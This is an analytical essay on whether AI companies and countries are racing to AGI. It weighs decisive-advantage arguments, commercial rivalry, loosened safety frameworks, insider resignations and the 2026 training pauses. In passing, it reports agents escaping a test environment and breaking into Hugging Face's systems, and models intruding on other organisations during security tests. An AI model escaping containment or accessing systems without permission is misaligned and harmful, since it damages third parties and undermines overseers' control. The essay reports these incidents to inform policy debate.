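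Their main objection is to the second step, in which rivals fail to copy the leader. They call AI knowledge "leaky" and say racing ahead often speeds up competitors by showing them what works. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. More recently, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges.

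Arbel and Tokson concede that some technologies spread very slowly. A few countries have kept their lead in stealth aircraft for decades, and the makers of the machines that print the most advanced chips have kept theirs for decades too. Such leads rest on factories, huge investments and skills that engineers learn on the job. An AI lead is partly of this kind because it depends on data centres full of chips, but it also depends on training methods, which a single researcher can take to another company. In Chivvis and Kahl (2025), *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race*, Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, estimates that America leads China by months in models and probably by years in chips.

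Theft could also close the gap. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level scale of computer security, on which only the top level would reliably keep out the best-equipped states. They put AI companies at level two or three, and think that reaching four or five would take much longer than a few months. Aschenbrenner thinks somebody could explain the key algorithmic secrets in an hour-long call, and that a rival with a stolen copy of an automated researcher could start its own intelligence explosion. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies take OpenBrain's best model in under two hours. Theft is a greater danger to a country's lead than to a company's, because Chinese spies who robbed Anthropic would not bring Google any closer to catching up.

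Other critics accept that one side might have much better AI, but doubt that it could turn this into military superiority. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point to research on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. If robotics develops slowly, factory capacity will limit how soon even a brilliant drone design can be produced. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), written for Foreign Affairs, Kahl argues that a lead in one part of AI does not automatically carry over to the others. He expects the United States to stay ahead in the most advanced models and China to gain ground in cheap exports and in putting AI into machines and factories. Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology quoted by the Lowy Institute, calls himself a sceptic "only of the decisive strategic advantage". He thinks America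 needs more power stations and factories, and companies that know how to use AI.

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI could defeat a nuclear power. According to Rendall and colleagues, he thinks countries could protect their weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, imagines sensors that find the quietest submarines and swarms of mouse-sized drones that sabotage missiles. Rendall and colleagues think it may be as hard for people to judge such a contest as it would be for gorillas to work out how humans might defeat them. But they add that fear of such abilities might be enough to make a country attack early in a crisis. A government that saw a rival about to gain a decisive advantage could also sabotage or bomb the rival's data centres. *AI 2027* accepts this, and expects the contest between states to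 end in war, a deal or something close to surrender.

### Being first and stopping everyone else

Even if all these critics are wrong and one side gains overwhelming superiority, it could keep that superiority only by stopping its rival from building the same technology later. Arbel and Tokson see three ways of doing this: conquering the rival, destroying its ability to do AI research and monitoring it indefinitely, or threatening it with annihilation until it submits.

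The closest precedent is the atomic bomb. The United States was the only country to have one from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack the Soviet Union while it had no bomb to retaliate with. Scott Alexander, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that America held back "because we weren't psychos, but the logic is sound".

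The episode counts against the idea that the first to arrive keeps its advantage. America had something close to a decisive strategic advantage, declined to use it, and four years later had a nuclear-armed rival. Anyone who believes a lead in AI would last has to explain why whoever held it would act differently. One possible answer is that AI might offer a way to disarm a rival without killing many people, which nuclear weapons never did.

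A better AI does not protect a country if its rival needs to succeed only once. If a Chinese system could disrupt American nuclear command a few per cent of the time, the United States could not tolerate that, even if an American system could disrupt China's far more reliably. It would have to keep China below that level of ability permanently, and it would need a way to confirm that China had stopped trying. Researchers have done little work on how to confirm this. If they found reliable methods, both countries could use them to call off the race beforehand, without either risking defeat.

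Companies would find it even harder to stop one another. OpenAI cannot inspect Google's data centres or order it to stop training models, and competition law forbids much milder ways of shutting out a rival. To make its lead permanent in Aschenbrenner's sense, a company would need a government to restrain its competitors, or would have to break the law on a scale no government could ignore.

Every step also depends on people staying in control of the AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think an intelligence explosion would make this less likely, because AI would change quickly, leaving little time for checks. So the rapid progress that could make a short lead decisive would also make it more likely that nobody, including the leader, gained the advantage.

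They use a small table of payoffs to show how these doubts affect the decision to race. The numbers show only which outcomes are better, and each is the payoff to the player choosing a row:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Race, as its supporters see it** | 4 | 2 |
| **Race, after allowing for catastrophic risks** | 4 | 1 |
| **Race, after also doubting a decisive advantage** | 3 | 1 |

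In the first version of the game, racing is better whatever the rival does. With the final numbers, racing and holding back are equally good if the rival holds back, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But racing is still better, by 1 to 0, if the rival races, so a player with any doubt that its rival will hold back would still race. Their conclusion therefore also depends on two other claims they make, that holding back makes a rival less likely to race and that cooperation has large benefits of its own. Both are plausible, but neither follows from doubts about a decisive advantage.

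Even a player that expects an enormous prize might prefer not to race for it. An earlier Lawfare article compares the two countries to runners at a starting line who can agree to cancel the race. A much faster runner has little reason to agree, but if the two are evenly matched, each has to take seriously the possibility of losing everything. Anthropic and OpenAI were roughly level at the end of 2026, so the same reasoning would apply to them if they thought first place was decisive.

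### Suleyman's case against winning

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division, said on the Moonshots podcast in December 2025, "I don't think there's really a winning of AGI." He said that everyone was going as fast as they could, but that a race implies a finish line and a zero-sum contest. Inshorts' *AGI is not a race* also quotes him as saying that a race implies "medals for one, two and three, but not five, six and seven". He expected knowledge to spread everywhere at about the same time. In the terms of Armstrong and colleagues' model, he was setting enmity close to zero, and developers who agreed with him would have little reason to cut corners.

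A month earlier, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) had proposed a different goal for Microsoft: AI that is superhuman in particular fields and has limited freedom to act. Suleyman's example was a diagnostic system that solved 85% of a medical journal's hardest cases, while doctors solved about 20%. If abilities arrive one field at a time, one company can lead in medicine while another leads in programming, and "winning AGI" doesn't mean much. Suleyman rejects the idea of a race with a finish line and a single prize, but he still describes "immense competitive pressure" between developers and a collective action problem, since those building less safe AI may be able to move faster.

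Microsoft has an obvious interest in this view. Until 2025, its contract with OpenAI barred it from pursuing AGI on its own and capped the size of the models it could train, according to *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for 'superintelligence'* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). When the restrictions ended, Suleyman told Goldman and Kahn that his team's culture was about "developing the absolute frontier", though getting fully onto that path would take several years. Prior (2026) reported in the Foreign Policy Journal that by June 2026 Microsoft was saying it had "closed an enormous gap" and was targeting Anthropic.

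On December 7, 2026, however, Suleyman said that Microsoft was deliberately staying two or perhaps three months behind the best models because being at the very front cost too much. The Chinese news service 财联社 (Cailian Press) reported this in *不追求最前沿！微软AI负责人：落后顶尖模型三个月是刻意为之* (2026) ("Not chasing the frontier! Microsoft's AI chief says trailing top models by three months is deliberate"). He planned to keep training larger models and to leave most of the expensive experiments to others. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had said the month before that being three to six months behind was a very good position. It let Microsoft use its chips efficiently while making money from OpenAI's models.

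It's hard to know how much of this was a choice. A company that spent years under a contractual limit would probably be behind anyway, and would naturally prefer to call that a strategy. But the reasoning makes sense for Microsoft whatever its motive. Microsoft is a major backer of OpenAI, has invested in Anthropic, and sells access to both companies' models, so its customers can use the best model and Microsoft gets paid whichever of the two is ahead. Few other followers have such an arrangement; xAI, for example, can't make up for falling three months behind by selling Claude.

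The argument is stronger on markets than on AGI. A growing market can support several companies, and knowledge has spread quickly enough for followers to catch up within months. Suleyman's conclusion that there is no finish depends on knowledge continuing to spread quickly even if AI research accelerates sharply, and evidence from 2025 can't show that it will. He may have become less relaxed since. Schwartz (2026) reports in *An unreleased AI tackled a 150-year-old math problem* that Suleyman warned people were "crossing a threshold" and that safety had to take priority. This doesn't contradict what he said about winning, because several companies can cross a threshold one after another. But the order might matter if the first company could do something irreversible before the second arrived.

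### What companies have won so far

So far the prizes have been commercial. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, a commentary for Fortune, gives the latest figures:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | $10 billion | Mixed with other products |
| Share of businesses' spending on direct access to AI models | 55% | A little over half of Anthropic's | Third, but much of its business AI is not counted |
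| Consumers | Gaining | Largest, with a shrinking lead | Gaining, through search and phones |
| Main source of new money | Share offering | Private investors | Its existing businesses |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues were each growing by roughly 50% a quarter, so their competition was not zero-sum. *AI 2027* had forecast that its leading company would earn $35 billion in all of 2026, with rivals three to nine months behind. Anthropic actually earned almost half that amount in a single quarter, and OpenAI's models were about as good as Anthropic's.

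Having the best model doesn't guarantee the most revenue. OpenAI had the best model for most of the time between GPT-4's release and June 2026, but Anthropic now earns more. Anthropic got ahead because its models are especially good at programming, which businesses pay a lot for. Pejic thinks OpenAI was wrong to put consumers first. Businesses that pay for direct access to a model can switch to another without rebuilding all their software, so Anthropic has to win their business again with each release. Arbel and Tokson note that users also care about price, speed and reliability, and don't all choose the most capable system.

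Being first has mattered more with the public. ChatGPT was the first chatbot to become widely popular, and four years later it still has the most users. People had learned its name and had little reason to look further. But this advantage came from releasing a product early, which is separate from any advantage of having the best model. ChatGPT has few of the network effects that protect a social network, where each new user makes the service more valuable to the others, so people can switch to Gemini without leaving their friends behind. Switching could become harder if assistants store years of information about a person's correspondence and habits, because a new assistant would start without it.

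A developer does not need the best model to attract staff either. Meta hired many researchers from its rivals in 2025, when its own models were far behind. Fortune reported in December 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. This tactic is useful only if people choose employers for reasons that a higher offer from a rival can't overcome. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take the movement of staff between laboratories as a sign that no real race to AGI was under way in 2025, since companies or countries in such a race would try much harder to prevent these moves.

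Companies that can commit early and pay for years have an advantage in securing contracts for computing power. An operator building a data centre cares more about whether a tenant will still be solvent when the centre opens than about who currently leads the rankings. Google depends on such contracts less than its rivals do, because it designs its own chips and runs its own cloud.

The clearest reward for being first in 2026 came from the stock market. Anthropic went public before OpenAI and raised $107 billion, including a private placement, in the largest debut in history. The offering valued it at $1.5 trillion, below the expected $2 trillion. Pejic argues that this made OpenAI's offering harder, because investors had a more cautious price to compare it with. OpenAI's operating loss in the last quarter was 24 times as large as Anthropic's, although the two companies' accounts differ. He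 concludes that the contest is now between Anthropic and Google. That is premature as a judgment about AI, since OpenAI's newest model was among the top two on Epoch AI's index in November. The order of listing may not have mattered much, because investors would have noticed OpenAI's losses even if it had gone first.

Investors also seem to reward scientific firsts. Anthropic's shares rose from about $82 to more than $110 in the week to December 1. Pejic attributes the rise partly to the company's inclusion in a major share index and partly to news that its models might have broken encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. In November, a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group had found that the result did not break the American standards.

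These rewards could still produce a lasting lead if money buys chips, chips produce better models, and better models bring in more money. Pejic thinks cash often translates "linearly" into model quality. Between GPT-4's release and September 2026, however, Google led Epoch AI's index for only 39 days despite being richer than Anthropic or OpenAI, and Meta never led despite spending heavily. Money seems necessary to stay near the front but not sufficient to get ahead. If rivals keep matching new models within months but need years to match chips and data centres, the company with the most computing power may have the most durable commercial advantage, whether or not it reaches AGI first.

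## How rivalry changes what developers release and how carefully

Developers may race even if finishing first brings no lasting advantage, because they act on what they believe they would gain. The evidence comes from their actions, their written commitments, and their employees' accounts. Actions are the hardest to fake, but the same action can have several motives. A written commitment shows when a company expects to hold back, though the company can usually rewrite it. Employees know more than outsiders about motives, but each sees only part of the company.

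### The code red

On December 1, 2025, Sam Altman sent OpenAI's staff a memo declaring a "code red". Google had released Gemini 3 about two weeks earlier and taken first place on Epoch AI's index. Google's Gemini app had 650 million monthly users, up from 450 million in July. ChatGPT still had more than 800 million weekly users, but its visits had fallen in November. Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford (2025), in *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race*, also cite an estimate that OpenAI had 27% of the business market and Anthropic 40%. OpenAI disputes that estimate, which comes from an investor in Anthropic.

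Altman wanted a "surge" to improve ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Delays Products Amid Competitive Pressure*, citing the Financial Times, reports that he postponed advertising, AI shopping agents and a personalised morning update called Pulse. Staff would work instead on making the chatbot faster, more reliable and more personal. The code red would last eight weeks and end with a big product update in late January.

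These delays were expensive, because OpenAI was counting on advertising and shopping to help it break even by 2030. A person briefed on the company's thinking told Kahn and colleagues that Altman sees a new competitive threat as a "pandemic" to fight before it spreads. "You just don't let any competitor get oxygen," he has said.

The episode is strong evidence that developers react to one another, but weak evidence of a race to AGI. A company racing to AGI would be more likely to move people from the chatbot to research, and would be reluctant to delay agents. Altman also wanted better models, but a former OpenAI researcher described the threat in purely commercial terms: OpenAI could lose the businesses that build on its models if Google's models became better, and its paying consumers if Google gave Gemini away. None of these accounts mentions shorter safety tests.

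Technology companies also declared emergencies like this long before anybody was close to AGI. More than a decade ago, Facebook held "lockdowns" to fend off Google's new social network. Google later declared its own code red over ChatGPT, and OpenAI declared others over DeepSeek and Claude before this one.

### Release dates

GPT-5.2 came out ten days after the memo. According to Sun (2025), The Verge had heard that OpenAI originally planned the release for later in December and moved it up to the 9th. Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications, told Fortune (2025) that the code red had helped with the release, "but that's not the reason it is coming out this week in particular".

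Simo was right that the code red did not produce the model. OpenAI had been building it for many months, and test customers had used it for several weeks, so Fortune concluded that OpenAI had finished it before the memo. But executives can bring forward the launch of a finished model. If The Verge's sources were right, rivalry brought this launch forward by three weeks at most.

In 2026 the leading companies' releases often fell close together. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, both came out in November. Companies that release models frequently will sometimes do so close together by chance, so the timing may not be deliberate. OpenAI and Anthropic have averaged 51 days between releases since late 2025. If they chose their dates independently, a release by one would have a 14 in 51 chance, or 27%, of falling within a week of a release by the other. With a third company releasing just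 as often, the chance of falling within a week of at least one rival's release would be 47%.

So the dates alone prove little. Better evidence comes from reports that a company changed its plans, such as The Verge's report about GPT-5.2 or the earlier report that Altman fast-tracked ChatGPT after hearing about Anthropic's chatbot.

### Time for testing

Frequent releases leave less time to test each model. A company that releases a model every seven weeks can't spend six months testing each one unless it tests several at once. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out rules for models that could cause severe harm, defined as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In it, OpenAI said it needed tests that suit "a faster cadence of model deployment", along with deeper checks from time to time.

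OpenAI attributed the faster releases to reasoning methods, which could bring out new abilities with less training than before and so let it finish better models more often. That is a good explanation of why frequent releases are possible, but not of why a company would choose them. OpenAI could have saved up several improvements and tested them together, which would be easier if no rival were about to release something better.

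Outsiders know little about how long developers hold models before release, and the evidence is mixed. OpenAI held GPT-4 for months, while test customers had GPT-5.2 for only "several weeks" before its release. These figures measure different things, since customers mostly test whether a model is useful. Anthropic probably also held the model behind Claude Fable 5 for months, and OpenAI slowed Astra's release. Waiting times may have shrunk for routine updates but stayed long for models that the companies consider dangerous.

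The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had in July disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Even if the newspaper was right, disbanding the team would not show that OpenAI tests less, because the same people could do the same work in other teams.

At about the same time, OpenAI was devoting more computing power to another precaution. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that its new monitoring of models has a computing overhead of about 20%, which is substantial for a company short of chips. OpenAI added the monitoring while customers, regulators and future shareholders were watching, after an embarrassing accident that summer in which its agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems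 of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI wrote that it feared "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

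OpenAI's promise leaves it a great deal of discretion. OpenAI would decide whether a rival's values and safety were good enough, and it would work out the details case by case. The promise also applies only if the rival is going to reach AGI before OpenAI does. Greg Brockman believes OpenAI has already reached AGI, and if he is right, no other project can now meet that condition.

It is unclear whether the promise still stands. OpenAI published new principles in April 2026, and Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, concluded that the company would no longer step aside for a safer rival. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, makes no promise to do so. He expects "periods where we need to collaborate" with governments and other AGI projects until they have solved serious safety problems, but he doesn't say what would trigger such a period. OpenAI could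 also collaborate on safety while continuing to compete.

But the charter containing the old promise was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026. Altman also promised that OpenAI would be transparent about when, how and why its operating principles changed, and OpenAI did not announce in the new principles that it had withdrawn the charter's promise. OpenAI seems to have stopped emphasising that promise without formally cancelling it, so a rival would be unwise to rely on it.

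### Safety rules that mention rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company calls "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, sets two levels of dangerous ability. A model at the "High" level makes existing dangers much worse, for example by helping somebody with only basic training to make a known biological weapon. OpenAI must put safeguards in place before releasing such a model. A model at the "Critical" level creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI needs safeguards even while developing it.

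In April 2025 OpenAI added an exception. It "may adjust" its requirements if "another frontier AI developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* attaches four conditions. OpenAI must first

- confirm rigorously that the risks in the world have really changed,
- acknowledge publicly that it is making an adjustment,
- judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and
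- keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics soon objected to this exception. The reasoning behind the exception is sound but incomplete. If anyone can already get help with a biological weapon from a rival's unprotected model, safeguards on OpenAI's model will stop few attackers. But a second unprotected model could add danger, for instance if it were more capable than the first or if the authorities had just shut the first one down.

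The last condition limits how far standards could fall. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 100, and OpenAI was at 80 when a rival released a dangerous model with safeguards of 40. OpenAI could then go down to 41. If the rival had the same rule, it could not cite OpenAI's 41 as a reason to go below 40. So standards would not keep falling indefinitely, but the least careful company could cause the others to lower their safeguards to just above its own level.

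The trigger is also narrow, since a rival has to release a dangerous model. The clause does not allow OpenAI to cut safeguards merely because a rival is ahead or has a dangerous model that it keeps to itself.

The rule for the Critical level is much stricter. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. One way AI could reach that level is by speeding up research so much that, for several months, a generational improvement such as from o1 to o3 takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. At that speed, a seven-week lead would represent as much progress as a 35-week lead at the 2024 pace. The rule could therefore require OpenAI to stop just when being ahead mattered most, so it is a good test of whether a company will put its own rules before a race.

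*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post from 2025, argued that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", partly because OpenAI had not worked out what to do about Critical abilities. By August 2026, Astra was close to the Critical level for cybersecurity, and OpenAI began rewriting the framework. The old version did not specify the safeguards for this level, so even a careful company would have had to rewrite it, although a company invites suspicion when it changes a rule just as the rule starts to constrain it.

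Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to OpenAI's framework, once included a promise to halt development of its models if it failed to control their risks. The promise applied whatever its rivals were doing, so Anthropic could have had to stop while OpenAI and Google carried on. Anthropic has since removed the pledge, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). It can still choose to pause alone, but it no longer has to. It has also said that it is taking action to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", but that statement doesn't specify what would make it stop.

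| Promise or rule | What triggers it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops competing and helps a rival | A safety-conscious rival is close to AGI and will get there first | In the charter as of August, but missing from the April principles |
| OpenAI may adjust its safeguards | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones | OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August |
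| OpenAI halts development | Its own model reaches the Critical level before it has specified adequate safeguards | As above |
| Anthropic halts development | It fails to control its models' risks | Removed |

Since 2018, both companies have moved away from promises that could force them to stop while a rival continued, as one would expect if each feared falling behind. This doesn't prove that they became less careful in practice, and each has sometimes held back when no written promise clearly required it. But a company that decides case by case does so under pressure from its rivals' new releases, and a promise made in advance should protect it from that pressure.

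### Why insiders say they keep going

On September 8, 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X, accusing both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

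Coxon had a different explanation for each company's behaviour. He thought many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic understood it well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no one else would act responsibly. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon considered the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake.

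The belief that Coxon attributes to Anthropic is enough to cause a race even if nobody cares about money or power. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% risk of disaster if it builds the first superintelligence and a 40% risk if its rival does. If it is sure that one of them will build it, it will think that getting there first halves the risk. It could cut its own precautions until the risk reached 39% and still think it was making the world safer. If the rival made the same estimate with the names reversed, both companies would hurry to build it first for the sake of safety, though at least one of their estimates would have to be wrong.

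The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "Jacob is correct here". (Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.) He personally put the chance that AI would kill everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" have one.

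Hubinger, a manager at Anthropic, made a more specific point than people often suggest when they quote him as agreeing that his company is racing recklessly. His sentence after "correct here" was about how seriously people at Anthropic take the danger. He also wrote, "I believe Anthropic is trying its best", which is hard to reconcile with Coxon's charge that the company is irresponsible. Stanciuc concludes that nobody at these companies thinks they can stop alone, because the least worried developer would take the lead. That fits what Coxon wrote, but Hubinger's short reply did not discuss rivals.

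Coxon's account deserves some weight. He had worked at both companies and was leaving the industry, so he was not promoting a new employer. But he was describing his colleagues' motives, and his posts gave no example of either company skipping a test to beat the other. The posts are better evidence of why people at Anthropic think they must continue than of what they would do without rivals.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has also objected to the pace. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes him as writing, two days before Coxon's resignation, that "racing forward at all costs" seemed absurd to anyone who grasped the stakes. He thought no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing its models at top speed for much longer. Altman had written in April that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things".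 He proposed sharing the technology so widely that nobody has the ring.

### The companies' own reasons for competing

OpenAI argued in its charter that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AGI affects society, because advocacy alone would not be enough. Eight years later, in *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), it defended competition itself, saying that it "drives progress, gives people choice, and helps prevent a concentration of power." Neither argument requires OpenAI to be first. A company in second or third place can influence policy, and it gives customers a choice just as well as the leader does.

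In the same post, OpenAI called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, arguing that without common rules, cautious companies would be left behind (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI did not explain who would check that companies obeyed or what would happen if one didn't.

If a company moves fast only because its rivals do, it should welcome rules that bind them all. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, doubts that AI companies welcome such rules. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. OpenAI might favour audits in principle but object to the details, or to having different rules in each state. Still, its lobbying is a reason to ask which binding rules it would accept.

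Another common reason given for not slowing down is competition with China. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on the day of Coxon's resignation that America couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". In The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued in 2025 that China was not racing to AGI. They said its government was more interested in getting businesses to use AI, and that American companies invoked a Chinese AGI to argue against regulation. Even if Bessent is right, his argument explains only why two American companies might both want to stay ahead of China, which is months behind, and not why they should hurry to beat each other.

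### Models that companies held back

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic gave a handpicked group of technology and cybersecurity companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a new model that was unusually good at breaking into computers. It did this instead of selling the model to everyone, so that these companies could strengthen their defences first. Axios' *Scoop* reports that no AI company had released a new model this way before. OpenAI was preparing a cybersecurity product for a small set of partners, separate from its next general model.

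Anthropic gave up sales to do this while rivals were catching up fast. Wendi Whitmore, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, expected another model with similar abilities to appear within weeks or months. Researchers at the security firm Aisle found that models already on the market could find some of the same flaws. A delay of weeks or months would not stop the ability from spreading, but it could give defenders time to repair the most important software.

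By August both companies had held models back, and OpenAI had paused some development. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the situation to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. He also listed less flattering explanations. The companies might have been short of computing power, wanted to cut spending before going public, or hoped to bring in rules that would keep newcomers out.

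Whatever the motive, holding back a release is better evidence against a commercial rush than against a race to AGI. Customers can't buy a model that stays inside the company, but its researchers can still use it. If the goal is to automate AI research, a developer can make progress without selling anything, and might even prefer to, because rivals can't distill an unreleased model. A pause in training is stronger evidence because it slows a company down in both races. OpenAI says its pause in September came "at a real competitive cost".

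### Microsoft and Amazon

Siegler reports that the chief executives of Microsoft and Amazon have both said publicly that they are content to let others lead. He thinks both companies want to direct each customer to the right model for the job, whoever made it. The two companies seem at first to be the clearest evidence that no race is under way.

Like Microsoft, however, Amazon is cushioned by large investments in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft and Amazon also still have teams trying to build frontier models, though less vigorously than the leaders. Siegler argues that if having the best model turned out to matter most, the two companies would want to own it rather than depend on suppliers.

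Patent-race models also predict that a firm will step back once it falls far enough behind. A company that gives up and buys shares in the two front-runners is making a sensible bet on the outcome. There would be stronger evidence against a race if a developer that was level with the leaders and had no stake in them decided it didn't need to keep up.

### Racing, or just selling?

Much of this behaviour would be normal in any fast-moving market. Film studios move release dates to avoid or undercut one another, and phone makers rush to match a rival's new camera. Carelessness doesn't prove there is a race either, because any business under pressure is tempted to spend less on things its customers don't notice. Diners notice slow service but not the temperature of the kitchen fridge, so cities inspect restaurants even though they aren't in a race. Similarly, AI customers notice a slow chatbot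 long before they notice that nobody checked whether it could help someone make a weapon.

Some actions do separate the two explanations:

| What a developer does | If it is competing for customers | If it is racing to automate AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Hurries out a model after a rival's success | Expected | Expected if it needs the revenue to pay for research |
| Moves staff from agents to its chatbot | Expected when the chatbot is losing ground | Surprising |
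| Keeps its best model for its own researchers | Surprising, because it loses sales | Expected |
| Saves on precautions that customers can't see | Tempting | Tempting |
| Publishes a method that would help rivals automate research | Possible, if it wins staff or customers | Very surprising |

OpenAI's conduct in December 2025 fitted the middle column. The evidence from late 2026, such as OpenAI's reported priorities and Anthropic's redactions, is closer to the last column. OpenAI may therefore have gone from mainly defending a product to mainly pursuing a goal it could reach before its rivals.

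The shift from selling products to speeding up internal research may be smaller than it looks. Agents that write code for OpenAI's researchers are also among the products that businesses pay most for, so the same spending supports both research and sales. Outsiders could learn more about the shift from the share of a company's chips devoted to work no customer will use, and from how long its researchers use each new model before customers get access.

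## The training pauses of 2026 as a test

Frontier developers rarely pause training, so outsiders seldom learn what one would do if a rival stopped. During security tests in 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got into other organisations' computer systems without permission. In response, OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading companies, halted some of their training for a few weeks that summer, and more than a thousand people in the industry asked for a way to slow everyone down together.

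If these companies were in a race in the strict sense, we would expect no developer to stop alone. If one did, we would expect its rivals to speed up or rush out models to take advantage. If the companies were in ongoing competition instead, a pause should look more like a carmaker shutting a production line to fix faulty brakes. The carmaker loses some sales and then carries on, and its competitors don't treat the closure as their one chance to win.

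The length of a pause matters, however. A short pause is evidence against a close finish that is weeks away, because a developer that stopped then would have little time to catch up. It is only weak evidence against a race that will finish in several years, since a developer could lose a few weeks now and still win.

### The letter of July 28

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the American government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing that work.

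The signatories wanted to be able to pause later, with help from a third party, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, as saying that "they don't want a pause". Zvi Mowshowitz, who reprinted the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thought so many people could sign because employees who disagreed about whether to slow down could still agree to prepare for it.

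A copy of the list from that day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety work at Google DeepMind. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies. By a count Mowshowitz quotes, about 10% of Anthropic's employees signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. He noticed that Elon Musk's company was missing.

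The signatories described each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They were well placed to know, so their description is good evidence that developers react to one another. But developers don't always give in to this pressure. A signature also doesn't commit the signatory's employer. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

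Critics attacked the letter for different reasons. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop." Others suspected the big companies of wanting rules that would keep newcomers out. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the letter was far too mild. He wrote that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, somebody would close it immediately.

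### Two partial pauses

OpenAI had stopped some training by then, or did so within two days. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported on July 30 that Sam Altman said the breach at Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause. The letter probably didn't cause that pause, although some people in the industry later credited it.

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" cybersecurity abilities in Astra, which it had not yet released. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security rules. A week later, Anthropic argued that the safeguards in its risk report made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

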